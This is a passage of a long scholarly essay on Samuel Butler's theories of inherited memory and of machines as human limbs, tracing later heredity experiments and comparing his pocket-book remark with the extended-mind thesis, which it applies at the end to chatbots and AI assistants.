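Ewald Hering, a leading physiologist, had stated the theory before Butler, in an 1870 lecture to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Vienna on memory as a universal function of organised matter. Butler first heard of the lecture on 26 September 1877 from a visitor (Charles Darwin's son Francis, according to Hartog), who said he very much liked a theory that referred all life to memory. Butler chose not to look it up because his book was almost ready for the press. In January 1878 he read an account of the lecture, found with relief that Hering agreed with him, and wrote to the *Athenaeum* to say so.

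Samuel Butler's letter to T. W. G. Butler supports his claim to have worked independently of Hering. He wrote it five months before July 1876, when *Nature* printed the English account of Hering's lecture. But their agreement does little to show that they were right, because both relied on the same resemblance between habit and heredity. Hering also suggested that memories persist as vibrations in living matter, and he had no evidence for that either.

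Hartog sets out the main objection fairly, although he rejects it. Animals grow from germ cells, which are eggs or sperm. Their other cells become muscle, skin and nerve, and these are the cells that receive impressions and change with use. When a blacksmith's arm grows stronger, his muscle cells change. For his son to inherit that strength, the muscle would have to alter the blacksmith's sperm in just the way that would later build a stronger arm. August Weismann, a German zoologist, argued from 1883 that changes in the body do not affect germ cells in this way. In his account, germ cells come from earlier germ cells in an unbroken line, and each body is a side branch of that line.

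Butler had drawn nearly the same picture in a letter of 1876. He asked the reader to leave out the parents' lives and consider the eggs alone, with each life between them as a long potato shoot leading from one tuber to the next. He used the picture to show that parent and child are one. But if a life is only a shoot, it is hard to see how anything the adult learns gets back into the tuber, which is Weismann's objection.

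Weismann also cut off the tails of mice for five generations, and none of their 901 young had a shortened tail. This result contradicts a story Butler quotes from Erasmus Darwin, that docking dogs' tails produced a tailless breed. It is little evidence against Butler's own theory, because cutting off a mouse's tail does not involve the mouse using or wanting anything. Hartog makes the same objection to mutilation experiments.

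Darwin's sterile insects are harder to explain by inherited habit. Worker ants leave no young, so they cannot pass on any habit they acquire, yet they have elaborate instincts, and in some species a soldier caste has enormous jaws. Inherited habit could explain the instincts if workers remember what fertile ancestors did before workers became sterile, but it cannot explain jaws that evolved afterwards. Selection can explain them, because the queen and her mates carry the same genes as the workers, and colonies with better soldiers produce more queens.

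In his introduction to Butler's book, Hartog answers Weismann by arguing that we may infer memory in a germ cell from how living things behave, even if we cannot imagine the mechanism. He says someone who knew only expensive cameras might insist that a cigar box with a pinhole could not take a picture. He is right that an unknown mechanism is no reason to reject a proven fact, but nobody had proved that germ cells have memory. The idea still had respectable support. The zoologist Richard Semon developed it in 1904 and coined the word "engram" for a stored trace, and Francis Darwin defended it before the British Association in 1908.

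### The experiments since

In 1909 William Castle and John Phillips reported that they had replaced the ovaries of a white guinea pig with those of a black one. They mated her with a white male, and all six of her young were black. The eggs had matured in a white body without taking on its colour. This result supports Weismann, but it doesn't directly test Butler's view because coat colour is not a habit.

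William McDougall tested whether learning is inherited. In the 1920s and 1930s he trained rats to leave a tank of water by a dim exit, because the bright one gave them a shock. Over more than thirty generations his rats made fewer and fewer mistakes, as Butler would have predicted. Wilfred Agar and colleagues in Melbourne repeated the work for twenty years and fifty generations, and also bred a line whose parents had no training. The untrained line improved and declined much as the trained one did, so training the parents could not have caused the changes.

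In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück used bacteria to test a question close to Butler's, whether useful variations arise by luck or in response to need. They grew many separate cultures and exposed each to a virus that kills most bacteria. If the bacteria became resistant in response to the virus, each culture should have had a similar number of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean. If resistance arose by chance beforehand, most cultures should have had few survivors, and a few in which it arose early should have had huge numbers. The counts varied enormously, which showed that in this case resistance had arisen by chance.

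Geneticists have since found exceptions. Many bacteria cut pieces from the DNA of an invading virus and store them in their own DNA, and their descendants use the pieces to recognise the same virus. This is about as close to Butler's inherited memory as anything biologists know. A bacterium can pass on the stored DNA because it is a single cell, with no separate line of germ cells that the DNA would have to reach.

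In plants and animals, the exceptions mostly involve epigenetic inheritance, in which organisms pass on changes in gene activity without changes to the DNA sequence. Cells make these changes by attaching small chemical groups to DNA or to the proteins that package it, or by producing short pieces of RNA. Some of these changes are lasting. Linnaeus described a toadflax with unusually symmetrical flowers in the 1740s, and in 1999 Pilar Cubas and colleagues traced the same form to chemical marks on a single gene.

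The nearest case to an inherited lesson comes from a worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Rebecca Moore, Rachel Kaletsky and Coleen Murphy reported in 2019 that worms which had learned to avoid a harmful bacterium passed the avoidance on for four generations. Other laboratories disagree about how robust this is. In 2025 one found the effect only in the worms' offspring, while another also found it in the next generation. Murphy's group traced the effect to a short RNA that the bacterium makes and the worm takes in with its food. Butler's theory requires the worm's experience of illness to affect its eggs, but even if the result holds, the avoidance is inherited because the bacterium's RNA happens to match one of the worm's genes.

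Mammals erase most of the chemical marks on their DNA twice in each generation, once in the cells that will become eggs and sperm and again in the early embryo. In 2014 Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler reported that when mice were trained to fear a smell, the next two generations were unusually sensitive to it. Critics have questioned the statistics, and nobody has fully explained how the sensitivity could be passed on.

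Epigenetic research has shown that some effects of a parent's life reach later generations, which Weismann had ruled out entirely. Butler's theory also requires that these effects add up over thousands of generations to make an eye or a digging foot, and that they tend to meet the animal's needs, but the research has shown neither.

### The limb view without inherited memory

Most of the 1865 essay does not depend on the later theory. A spade adds to what a man can do, whether his arm came from ancestral effort or from selection among chance variations. The argument from fingernails and hammers also holds either way, because it concerns what belongs to a body now, not how the body came about.

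Inventions still evolve much as Butler thought organs do, since people improve them on purpose and pass the improvements on. But people pass the design of a better plough from one generation to the next through ordinary memory, helped by drawings and old ploughs.

Butler can no longer claim that a leg is a machine its owner made, or that people make their tools by a faster version of the process by which moles made their feet. One can still compare a leg with a machine, since both do work and wear out, but they have different kinds of origin.

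The failure of *Life and Habit* restores the essay's opening contrast between limbs that evolve and limbs that people choose, with one qualification. James Mark Baldwin, an American psychologist whom Hartog also discusses, described in 1896 how an animal's habits can affect which inherited variations do best, as carrying a stick might have done for Butler's ape. So the wants of the moles' ancestors may have influenced which feet succeeded, although they did not make the feet broader.

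## Why Butler kept both views in use

Butler called the successor view a mistake in his 1865 essay, but he expanded that view for a London paper the same summer and gave it most of three chapters in *Erewhon* seven years later. He also kept the limb view and developed his theory of heredity from it. He gave several explanations between 1865 and 1901, to different people and for different purposes, and they do not all agree.

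### What Butler told his readers and Darwin

The earliest and clearest explanation comes at the start of "The Mechanical Creation", the London article of 1 July 1865, which Kerrigan (2011) examines alongside the two pieces from The Press in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development*. Butler writes that it is not easy at first to decide whether to regard machinery as "the commencement of a new phase of life", as distinct from animals as animals are from plants, or as "the process by which man's body is at present undergoing modification and improvement". He promises to explore the consequences of each view in this article and another to follow, but according to Kerrigan, he never got round to the second.

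This largely explains why Butler let the London article appear while his essay correcting it was on its way to New Zealand. In the article, he said he was setting out one of two possibilities. But this does not explain why he told readers in Christchurch that this possibility was a mistake.

*Erewhon* came out at the end of March 1872, and some reviewers took the machine chapters as ridicule of Darwin. Butler next explained himself privately, in a letter to Darwin on 11 May (Darwin Correspondence Project, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*). He called the idea that machines are about to supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first developed "for mere fun". He said he used it in the novel to show what absurd propositions people can defend with "a little ingenuity and distortion". His intended target was Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, which argues from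 likenesses between nature and the Bible that God is the author of both.

Butler gives Darwin several reasons for hiding this target. The novel already contained as much heresy as it could bear, an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and the chapters were more amusing without one. People also think harder about a puzzle, he adds, which is why advertisers ask "Who is Griffiths?" (Griffiths made safes, and his slogan appeared on walls in the 1860s, according to the editors' notes to Butler's letter.)

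Butler admired Darwin and was afraid of having offended him, so he had good reason to play down the chapters. The London article of 1865 supports part of his defence. He wrote there that the last thing he wished was to throw ridicule on Darwin's great work, and he had no angry reviews to answer at the time. His claim about the bishop has less support. Nothing in the 1863 letter suggests that he was aiming at the *Analogy*, and Butler himself dates that aim to the novel. It was an awkward target to mention to Darwin, who had put a quotation from the *Analogy* at the front of the second edition of the *Origin*. Within a few years, Butler was using the bishop's short dissertation on personal identity, printed with the *Analogy*, to build his own theory of heredity. He does not mention the limb view to Darwin.

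In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, published that July, Butler repeated publicly that he never meant to laugh at Darwin. He called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and refused to name the book he was aiming at. The preface adds little independent support to the letter, since he wrote the two within weeks of each other and for the same purpose. In 1901 he said that he was not particularly proud of this preface, and that an inexperienced writer whose head has been turned by success "is not to be trusted with a preface".

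Butler wrote *Unconscious Memory* (1880) after he had quarrelled with Darwin and no longer needed to please him. In it he recalls that there was "plenty of amusement" in the successor view, but that he knew he would have to leave it sooner or later. He thinks the second article was much worse than the first, "though I believed more in the views it put forward". While writing *Erewhon*, he says, he thought it best to regard machines as limbs, although this did not satisfy him. He says he gave the limb view only a couple of pages in the novel because he had lost his copy of the article and because "there was more amusement in the other view".

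Butler was writing seventeen years after the first letter, and he admits that he cannot remember exactly what he thought in 1863. He dates the second article two years too early. He also had a motive for making his progress look orderly, since he wanted to show that he had reached his theory without help from Hering. The lost copy is a doubtful reason too, because he seems to have had a copy or draft beside him when he wrote the novel, which leaves amusement as the remaining reason.

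Butler's statement about what he believed is more reliable than his dates. It agrees with the 1865 essay, where he called the successor view a mistake, and with the 1872 letter, where he called it absurd, even though he made the three statements to different audiences and with different motives.

In *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887), however, Butler wrote that all his other work on biology developed from the chapter on machines, though he had not at first fully known what he was driving at. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, contrasts this with the letter to Darwin, which he doubts. He remarks that a satirist who expects readers to miss his intention is writing in the wrong genre. But Butler's two statements can both be true. In 1872 he said it was absurd to forecast that machines would supplant us. He later developed the comparison between machines and living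 bodies, which someone can accept without accepting the forecast.

### The better story

Butler's remark about amusement supports a literary explanation. He also told Darwin that the drier part of the novel before the machine chapters "wanted a little relieving", and that he counted on the argument's plausibility to help the book's reception. In a June 1872 letter quoted by Kerrigan, he told his friend Eliza Savage that *Erewhon* was "a mere peg" for anything he had a mind to say. The idea that machines may enslave us gives a novelist a threat, a civil war and a reason for a country to have no machinery, while the idea that an umbrella is an organ is funny but doesn't lead to any events.

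This explains well how much space each view gets in *Erewhon*, but not why Butler devoted the 1865 essay to the less amusing view. It also does not explain why he put the limb view in the novel at all, since the Erewhonians could have destroyed their machines without hearing a reply. Perhaps he included it because he believed it, as his recollection of 1880 suggests. He may also have wanted to reuse earlier work, since he recalled in 1901 that the novel began when a friend suggested adding to his old articles and stringing them together.

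### Arguing against himself

Butler's habit of attacking himself in print went back to a letter he signed "A. M." in 1863. He explains in the *Note-Books* that he was answering the Bishop of Wellington "as though I were someone else", and that he attacked himself over his 1862 dialogue on Darwin "to keep up the deception". In lines that Kerrigan quotes, A. M. complains that the dialogue's author writes "with the tone of a partisan", then concedes that he wrote in earnest about a serious subject.

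One speaker in the dialogue says, "I believe in Christianity, and I believe in Darwin." He admits that the two appear irreconcilable, but because he thinks both are true, he expects the conflict to prove only apparent. He warns against planing a little off each and gluing them together. Butler had by then given up the miraculous part of Christianity, so the speaker does not fully represent his views. Still, an author who had written that speech could easily have kept two accounts of machinery without reconciling them.

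Butler took this habit of arguing both sides furthest in *The Fair Haven* (1873). He invented an orthodox author, John Pickard Owen, who defends the Resurrection against an anonymous pamphlet. *The Rock*, a conservative church paper, devoted space in two issues to the merits of Owen's defence. But Butler had written the pamphlet himself and published it privately in 1865. It concluded that the evidence for the Resurrection was insufficient. So writing on both sides of a question did not necessarily mean that he was undecided.

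The habit is well documented, and it explains the form of "Lucubratio Ebria", in which Butler corrects Cellarius as if he were a stranger. But A. M. attacked the author of the dialogue while still taking his side against the bishop, whereas in 1865 Butler rejected Cellarius's conclusion. Kerrigan suggests that Butler took "sheer delight" in setting competing interpretations against each other. That is a reasonable guess, but Butler never gives it as his reason, and it does not explain why he chose this particular alternative.

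### A hypothesis about life

Butler writes in 1880 that "one must start with a hypothesis, no matter how much one distrusts it," and he describes how he came to this one. Darwin had traced living things back to one or a few simple germs, and his readers wanted to know where those had come from. Butler thought such wet, slimy things could not have survived a journey through space, because they would die if they travelled slowly and burn up like meteors if they travelled fast. He also ruled out a creator resembling a human being, because under the theory of evolution such a being could only be a result of the process. He concluded that the germs must have developed from matter that was not alive.

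Butler suggests that life may be only a very complicated mechanism. He observes that a kitten pounces on the tag of a shoe-string because it cannot see what makes the tag move. A grown cat knows better but will still pounce on a clockwork mouse. People might likewise mistake a toy for a living thing if it responded suitably to every emergency of life. A man might be such a toy, made to run for seventy or eighty years. If men are machines complicated enough to pass for living things, other machines might become equally complicated, especially since people are doing their best to make them so.

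The successor view starts with mechanism and works up to life, while the limb view starts with a living body and adds machinery to it. Butler compares the problem to a knot and says mechanism was the easiest strand for him to pick at.

Kerrigan bases his interpretation on this passage. He accepts that Butler's 1863 letter was mostly play, and quotes the critic Basil Willey, who thought Butler was seeing how high he could build "a card-castle of ideas". But Kerrigan argues that Butler became more serious with each attempt. In his account, the view of machines as limbs was a second hypothesis, and the idea of limbs as machines, which led to *Life and Habit*, was a third.

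The London article is the best evidence that Butler used the two views as hypotheses, because in it he presents them as alternatives at the time rather than recalling them later. It fits less well with the idea that his belief in the limb view grew steadily. Butler says that he left the successor view "at once", yet in July 1865 he was presenting it to new readers as an open possibility. Kerrigan treats the successor view's later appearance in *Erewhon* as the reuse of a hypothesis Butler had rejected, which is plausible for 1872 but not for 1865. Butler was probably still trying out both views that summer, while already preferring the limb view.

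This explanation fits his claim that he developed the idea for fun, since people can work out a hypothesis for fun. Butler said something similar about his theory of heredity. Allen quotes his statement in *Life and Habit* that he is in "very serious earnest" throughout the book, and his admission that when he began writing on the subject he "did not seriously believe in it".

The Siamese twins in the preamble to "Lucubratio Ebria", one substance and one shadow, also suggest a mixture of play and seriousness. They probably don't stand for the two views of machines, even though Butler cannot free either twin without killing both. He introduces them before he mentions machines, and he soon rejects the successor view, which would be odd if the two views were inseparable. Kerrigan thinks the substance is a device seen in the ordinary way, as an object, and the shadow is the same device seen as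 a limb.

Butler used the image again in the London article, this time to introduce the successor view, and called his views "half-shadow, half-substance". So in the summer of 1865 he apparently thought that each view mixed truth with fancy, and he did not claim he could separate them. This is evidence that he meant neither view as a plain statement of fact or a mere joke, but it does not prove that he thought one view needed the other.

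### The line between living and lifeless things

By 1880 Butler held an opinion that might have let him keep both views. He wrote that he was sure only that the distinction between the organic and the inorganic is "arbitrary". He found life so hard to think about that he took refuge in mechanism, then found mechanism so inconceivable that it was easier to call it life again. He preferred to start with every molecule as a living thing, and explain death as the breaking up of an association, than to start with lifeless molecules and "smuggle life into them".

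If Butler was right, a steam engine and a leg are both alive to some degree. The anti-machine writer could then say that engines are alive, and the defender of machines could say that they are our limbs, without contradicting each other on that point.

But Butler says that he had come to this opinion "only of late". Allen describes a change of mind that supports the date. In *Life and Habit* Butler had written that matter which cannot remember is dead, but in 1880 he withdrew the implication that such matter exists. The opinion came too late to explain why he used both views in 1865 and again in *Erewhon*.

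In his 1910 introduction, Hartog considered the new opinion a retreat. According to Hartog, Butler had until then separated living things from lifeless ones, and tools from other lifeless things. A tool has a purpose as well as a history, because somebody made it or picked it up to do a job, whereas a stone lying in a field has only a history. Butler had relied on this distinction when he called tools the external organs of living beings, but it is much harder to keep if every molecule has a will of its own.

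Butler had played with the idea earlier. The anti-machine writer in *Erewhon*, in a passage that Atmore prints, asks where consciousness begins and ends, and "Who can draw the line?" Butler also recalled that one of his first notes in New Zealand compared all things to either a knife or a piece of string, because they either separate things or join them. He added that one should never look at a knife without also thinking of it as string, since it helps bring potatoes into a man's stomach. Kerrigan quotes the note, though the original notebook no longer existed when Butler described the note. These passages show that Butler liked blurred boundaries. This may have made him content to keep two descriptions of machines, but that is conjecture.

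Machines are separate individuals in the successor view but parts of people in the limb view. Blurring the boundary between living and nonliving things would not reconcile the two, because two things can both be alive, as two sheep are, without one being a limb of the other. To reconcile them, Butler would have had to give up the line between a person and everything else, and in 1887 he decided that this line was worth keeping, however rough it was.

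### One argument or two

Allen doubts that the two arguments over which the Erewhonians fight a civil war are really different. He thinks both sides blur the difference between machines and living bodies, and that Butler himself concludes that matter is alive. He describes Butler as a satirist "captured by a serious thought" that he could sometimes express only in a satirical tone. This reading fits Butler's books of the 1880s better than his articles of the 1860s. Allen also describes "Lucubratio Ebria" as an expansion of the 1863 letter, although Butler rejects the letter's conclusion in it. He also attributes lines by the anti-machine writer directly to Butler.

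Atmore is more cautious. He calls *Erewhon* a jeu d'esprit, a piece of wit, and leaves open how far Butler expected readers to take it seriously. His analysis of the arguments does not depend much on the answer. He reads some of them as parodies of natural theology. For example, the anti-machine writer credits a potato in a dark cellar with "low cunning" because it grows towards the light, and Atmore reads this as a reductio ad absurdum of inferring intentions from useful behaviour.

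He may be right about what Butler meant in 1872. But five years later Butler used much the same reasoning to argue in earnest that an unborn child knows how to make its own eyes. His letters and prefaces do not settle whether he came to believe his own parody or had never meant it only as parody.

Kerrigan points out that both Erewhonian writers argue by analogy, and he concludes that Butler was mocking the anti-machine writer's wild conclusions rather than his method. But Butler told Darwin that he wanted to show how a departure from scientific method could make absurd propositions plausible. If Butler was mocking the method, the mockery also applies to the limb view, because the writer who defends machines relies on an analogy between a spade and an arm, though Butler never says he intended this.

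The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari went further in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). They begin with two familiar claims, that organisms are only more perfect machines and that machines are only extensions of organisms. Butler, they argue, pushes both claims until they are no longer distinct. He questions the unity of both organism and machine, describing the organism as a swarm of smaller creatures and the machine as a society whose parts have many different makers. Deleuze and Guattari conclude that it no longer matters whether we call machines organs or organs machines, and that man is equally a machinate mammal and an aphid living on machines.

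This interpretation is conjecture as an explanation of why Butler kept both arguments, because he never says that he meant them to merge. It is a good account of where the arguments can lead, and the swarm and the society are both in *Erewhon*, but both come from the anti-machine writer. The defender still needs a single owner for all the limbs, and his millionaire is a definite person with a special train.

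Deleuze and Guattari also leave out part of the disagreement. The successor view includes a prediction about who will rule as well as a theory of what machines are. Even if the two Erewhonian writers agreed that organs are machines and machines are organs, they would still disagree about whether to destroy the engines.

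## Butler's pocket-book and the extended mind

Almost all the added limbs Butler lists in The Press do bodily work, such as umbrellas and false teeth, but just after the knife and the pencil case he writes, "His memory goes in a pocket-book." He gives no argument for this and moves straight on to spectacles and wigs. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued at length for a very similar idea, which they called the extended mind. This is the thesis that objects outside the skull, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's thinking or memory.

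In 1865 "pocket-book" could mean a wallet for banknotes and papers or a small book for notes. Butler must have meant the book, and he carried one himself. Festing Jones writes in the preface to the *Note-Books* that Butler began early in life to write down anything he wanted to remember. Butler explained in one of the notes that thoughts fly so fast that one must shoot them.

### Otto and his notebook

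*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in imagination takes a player about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about three-tenths of a second. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated these times, found that players often press the button to see whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently, since it does the same work.

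Philosophers call the rule behind this argument the parity principle: we should judge a process by what it does, regardless of where it happens. On this principle, if something outside the head does a job that we would unhesitatingly call part of thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of the thinking.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known case extends the argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions as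 Inga's memory guides hers. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even if everything inside his head had been the same.

Clark and Chalmers answer several objections by pointing out that Inga's memory has the same weakness as Otto's notebook. A thief might take the notebook, but a surgeon might also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto cannot consult the notebook in the shower, just as Inga cannot consult her memory while she is asleep. Another objection is that Otto has to look at a page, whereas Inga simply remembers. They reply that in the film *The Terminator*, the Terminator sees what he recalls displayed before his eyes, and they think this is still memory.

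Clark and Chalmers do not extend the argument to every notebook. Otto's counts because he rarely acts without consulting it when it would help, can get at the information easily, and trusts what he finds without checking. He also consciously accepted each piece of information in the past, which is why it is in the book. They are less sure that belief requires this last condition, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

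### Would the pocket-book pass?

A man of 1865 with a sound memory would have known his friends' names without looking in his pocket-book, and would have needed it only for things like appointments and the price of a horse. Clark and Chalmers discuss a similar case, that of a Filofax, a pocket organiser of the late twentieth century. It resembles Otto's notebook if its owner rarely acts without consulting it, but its contents count less clearly among his beliefs if he often answers "I don't know" without looking. By this standard, the pocket-book holds its owner's memory only on the few subjects he habitually leaves to it, so Butler's sentence is an exaggeration.

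The owner can easily reach the book in his pocket, although an older man may need spectacles, which Butler also counts as limbs, to read it. He will probably trust his own handwriting. But publishers also sold pocket-books with printed almanacs and tables. An owner might trust a printed table he had never read, but under the condition of past acceptance, the table would be a work of reference and not yet part of his memory.

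So a pocket-book can meet the conditions if its owner relies on it enough. Butler, however, gives no conditions and no test of what makes something mental. When he limits his remarks to physical organisations, he sets aside will, truth and endurance but not memory. That groups memory with the physical things, such as the whiskers and the umbrella. He may have done this without much thought, but it fits *Life and Habit*, where he treats memory as a property of living matter.

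Clark and Chalmers would exclude most of Butler's list from the mind. They distinguish actions that help someone think, such as turning a shape to see whether it fits, from actions that change the world for the sake of the change, such as putting cement into a hole in a dam. A spade or a wig could never be part of its owner's mind, even if he always had it with him, because neither does a job we would call thinking if it happened in the head. A watch is a better candidate, since it replaces its owner's guesses about the time.

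Clark and Chalmers give examples similar to Butler's coachman. They suggest that a waiter who knows what a regular customer likes might hold some of the customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and that a person's secretary or accountant might also hold some of that person's beliefs. This requires a high degree of trust, reliance and access, whereas Butler's rich man only has to pay the coachman's wages.

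Butler also draws a conclusion about the person similar to that of Clark and Chalmers. For Butler, a berth on a steamship can become part of a man's identity, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is a combination of a living body and outside resources. But Butler usually imagines someone in charge at the centre, as when he gives the rich man's desires a helm. The anti-machine writer in *Erewhon* calls the eye a machine for "the little creature that sits behind in his brain" to look through. Neill reads this as a sign that even the enemy of machines saw how far the body reaches into them. The passage also places the viewer inside the skull, which Clark and Chalmers deny is the boundary of the mind.

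### Resemblance without a known link

Neill writes that in many ways Butler "forecasted" the case of Otto. Butler's one sentence about a pocket-book does not support so strong a claim. Clark and Chalmers compare Otto with Inga to ask whether any difference between them matters, and Butler makes no such comparison. Neill also cites *Life and Habit*, where Butler asks how we can separate the parasites inside us from the influence of other creatures outside. That question is about where a living thing ends, and it does not help to decide what counts as thinking.

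She has better evidence in Butler's later essay "Thought and Language", where he writes that written symbols extend the range over which one mind can communicate with another, and that a writer's mind can live as long as there are "ink, paper, and readers". In this passage something of the mind does survive outside the body. But Butler is describing communication between people, whereas Otto uses his notebook to retrieve what he already knew.

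Atmore calls the pocket-books in *Erewhon* extensions of memory and links them to the psychologist Richard Gregory and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that tools give their users intelligence. The entry on Butler in Critical Posthumanism compares him with the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who argued that human beings and their technology developed together. Stiegler is arguably the closer match for the essay as a whole, because Butler's story of the stick and the hand describes how tools changed the mind over many generations, whereas Otto's notebook helps one man within his lifetime.

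There is no evidence that Clark and Chalmers knew "Lucubratio Ebria", and they do not cite Butler. According to Chalmers's page *"The Extended Mind": Early Drafts*, Clark wrote the first version, "Mind and World: Breaching the Plastic Frontier", and Chalmers joined him for the second. Both drafts date from March 1995, when the two were colleagues at Washington University. Chalmers later wrote that he had been told of hints of the idea in Dewey, Heidegger and Wittgenstein, but did not mention Butler. Neill compares Butler with Clark and Chalmers without claiming that he influenced them. They could easily have thought of the notebook example on their own, since a notebook is the most obvious memory aid.

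### Part of the mind, or only a tool?

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have argued since 2001 that supporters of the extended mind mistake a cause of thinking for a part of it. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. A pencil helps a mathematician to add, but this does not show that the pencil thinks. Adams and Aizawa make the point with a joke in which the pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to the mathematician.

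Clark and Chalmers can reply that they never relied on connection alone. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because it functions as a memory, and his constant use of it allows it to do so. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, a 2017 defence of the thesis, puts the point in terms of content and vehicle. Otto's and Inga's beliefs have the same content, the museum's address, and differ only in their vehicle, which is paper for him and brain tissue for her.

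This reply raises the question of what makes anything a vehicle of thought. Adams and Aizawa answer that thought needs content of its own. The marks "53rd Street" mean something only because English speakers have agreed to use them that way, while Inga's brain states supposedly mean what they do without anyone's agreement. *Extended mathematical cognition* (2019) argues that some marks on paper do have content of their own. Its examples are new symbols that mathematicians introduce for possibilities they do not yet understand, so the symbols have no agreed meaning to borrow. Even if this is right, it does not help Otto, whose notebook is in ordinary English.

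Clark's own reply is more useful here. People can picture a diagram of overlapping circles and reason with it. The circles have their meaning by convention, yet picturing them is plainly thinking, so a process can be mental even if some of its parts get their meaning from elsewhere. This refutes a rule that every part must have content of its own. It does not prove that a notebook can be part of a mental process, because the pictured circles are still in a head that has plenty of such content.

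Robert Rupert proposed an alternative in 2004, in which people depend heavily on tools when they think, and tools may change how they think, but the mind stays within the organism. He thinks this explains everything the extended mind explains and requires a smaller change in our ideas. He also points out that brains and notebooks work differently. People who have learned one set of word pairs find it harder to learn a new set with the same first words, because the old pairs interfere. They also remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them. Otto's notebook shows neither effect.

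Supporters of the extended mind answer that such details do not matter, because somebody whose brain lacked these effects would still have memories. That is fair, but it weakens one argument for the extended mind. Clark and Chalmers recommend their wider notion of belief partly because they think it picks out a more natural category that is more useful in explanation. The more differences between brains and notebooks we have to ignore, the less that category can explain.

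Jerry Fodor defended the ordinary boundary between mind and world in his London Review of Books review of Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*. He thought the distinction robust enough, and held that dealings between a creature's mind and the world are usually "mediated by thought". Otto has to see and understand the page before the address can guide him. Clark and Chalmers had already replied that, within the larger system of Otto and his notebook, reading is a flow of information from one part to another, not perception. They say the opposite view begs the question, but their reply does too, since it assumes that Otto and the notebook are one system.

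The parity principle cannot settle whether consulting a pocket-book counts as remembering, because an opponent can apply it in the other direction. If looking things up in a book isn't remembering, then looking them up in an implant might not be remembering either, even though the implant is in the head.

Critics also object that too much will count as mind. If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, perhaps a telephone directory is part of its owner's memory, or a library part of its readers'. Clark and Chalmers say that the Internet would probably fail their conditions unless the user were unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting of them. Few people fit that description in 1998, but because of smartphones, many now do. The conditions still limit what counts as mind, but what meets them changes with people's habits.

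Most of these objections also apply to the limb view. Butler cannot infer that a spade is part of the digger just because it contributes to digging. The demand for original meaning affects only the pocket-book, because nobody expects other limbs to mean anything. Rupert's view has an obvious bodily version, in which a man uses an umbrella but his body ends at his skin. The limb view would be preferable only if it explained something that this simpler description does not. The experiments on how the brain adjusts to hand-held tools offer a little support of this kind for the spade. There is none for a berth on a steamship, because a man with a berth can do exactly what a man with a ticket can do. The complaint about excess is the strongest against Butler, since he sets no conditions that would limit what counts as part of a Rothschild, though the excess was part of his joke.

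The thesis is most convincing for Otto, who could hardly run his life without one particular book. Butler's sentence is about a man who also has a good memory of his own, and Rupert's description of a memory helped by a notebook seems to fit him better.

### From the notebook to the chatbot

In May 2025 Clark applied the thesis to generative AI in a short article in *Nature Communications*. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that such systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind. He also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that ensure that handing over some of our thinking improves our minds rather than degrades them. He gave the board game Go as one encouraging example, because human players began to make more original moves after programs had beaten the best of them.

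*Doom Researching* describes researchers who hand over very different amounts of their work to an AI system. In the mildest case, a researcher asks it to find a reference or convert a unit and makes the judgements himself. Another has it summarise publications that he then does not read. In the most extreme case, a researcher lets it decide which questions matter and what to conclude. A pocket-book might supply the reference, if its owner had written it down, but it could not do the rest.

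An AI assistant easily meets some of the conditions. It is on the phone in its owner's pocket, and it can answer questions about things he never wrote down. But it is less constant than it looks, because it may need a connection or a subscription. It can also answer the same question differently on different days, whereas the entry in Otto's notebook remains 53rd Street.

Trust is the difficult condition, because Otto does not check his notebook, whereas users of language models (the systems behind chatbots) should check the output, which can be wrong and still sound confident. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic acceptance as the main way in which teams of people and AI systems fail, and concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". On this argument, the people who meet the condition of trust are those who use the model badly.

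This is right about careful users, but careless ones may still have extended minds. The conditions are meant to identify which things are part of a mind, and a part can be unreliable. If Inga trusts a false memory, it is still her memory. Someone who believes whatever a chatbot tells him might therefore have extended his mind with an unreliable memory. That would strengthen Clark's call for hygiene, because the errors would be the user's own.

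*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers a looser notion, the "AI extender", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019. An extender adds to what a person's mind can do, and the person need not trust it automatically. Unlike a notebook or a calculator, it can also adapt to its user. The risks are that the extended ability wastes away, the user becomes dependent, or somebody manipulates the user through the extender. This notion is much closer to Butler's idea of a limb, because he also requires that a limb add a new power and does not require that its user trust it.

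*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* discusses the extended mind alongside an older approach called distributed cognition, which studies how thinking is spread across people, objects and established practices. For example, a student may set the goal and write the request, and the AI's response may lead her to reframe the problem. Researchers using this approach can ask what she and the AI each contributed without first deciding whether the software is part of her mind.

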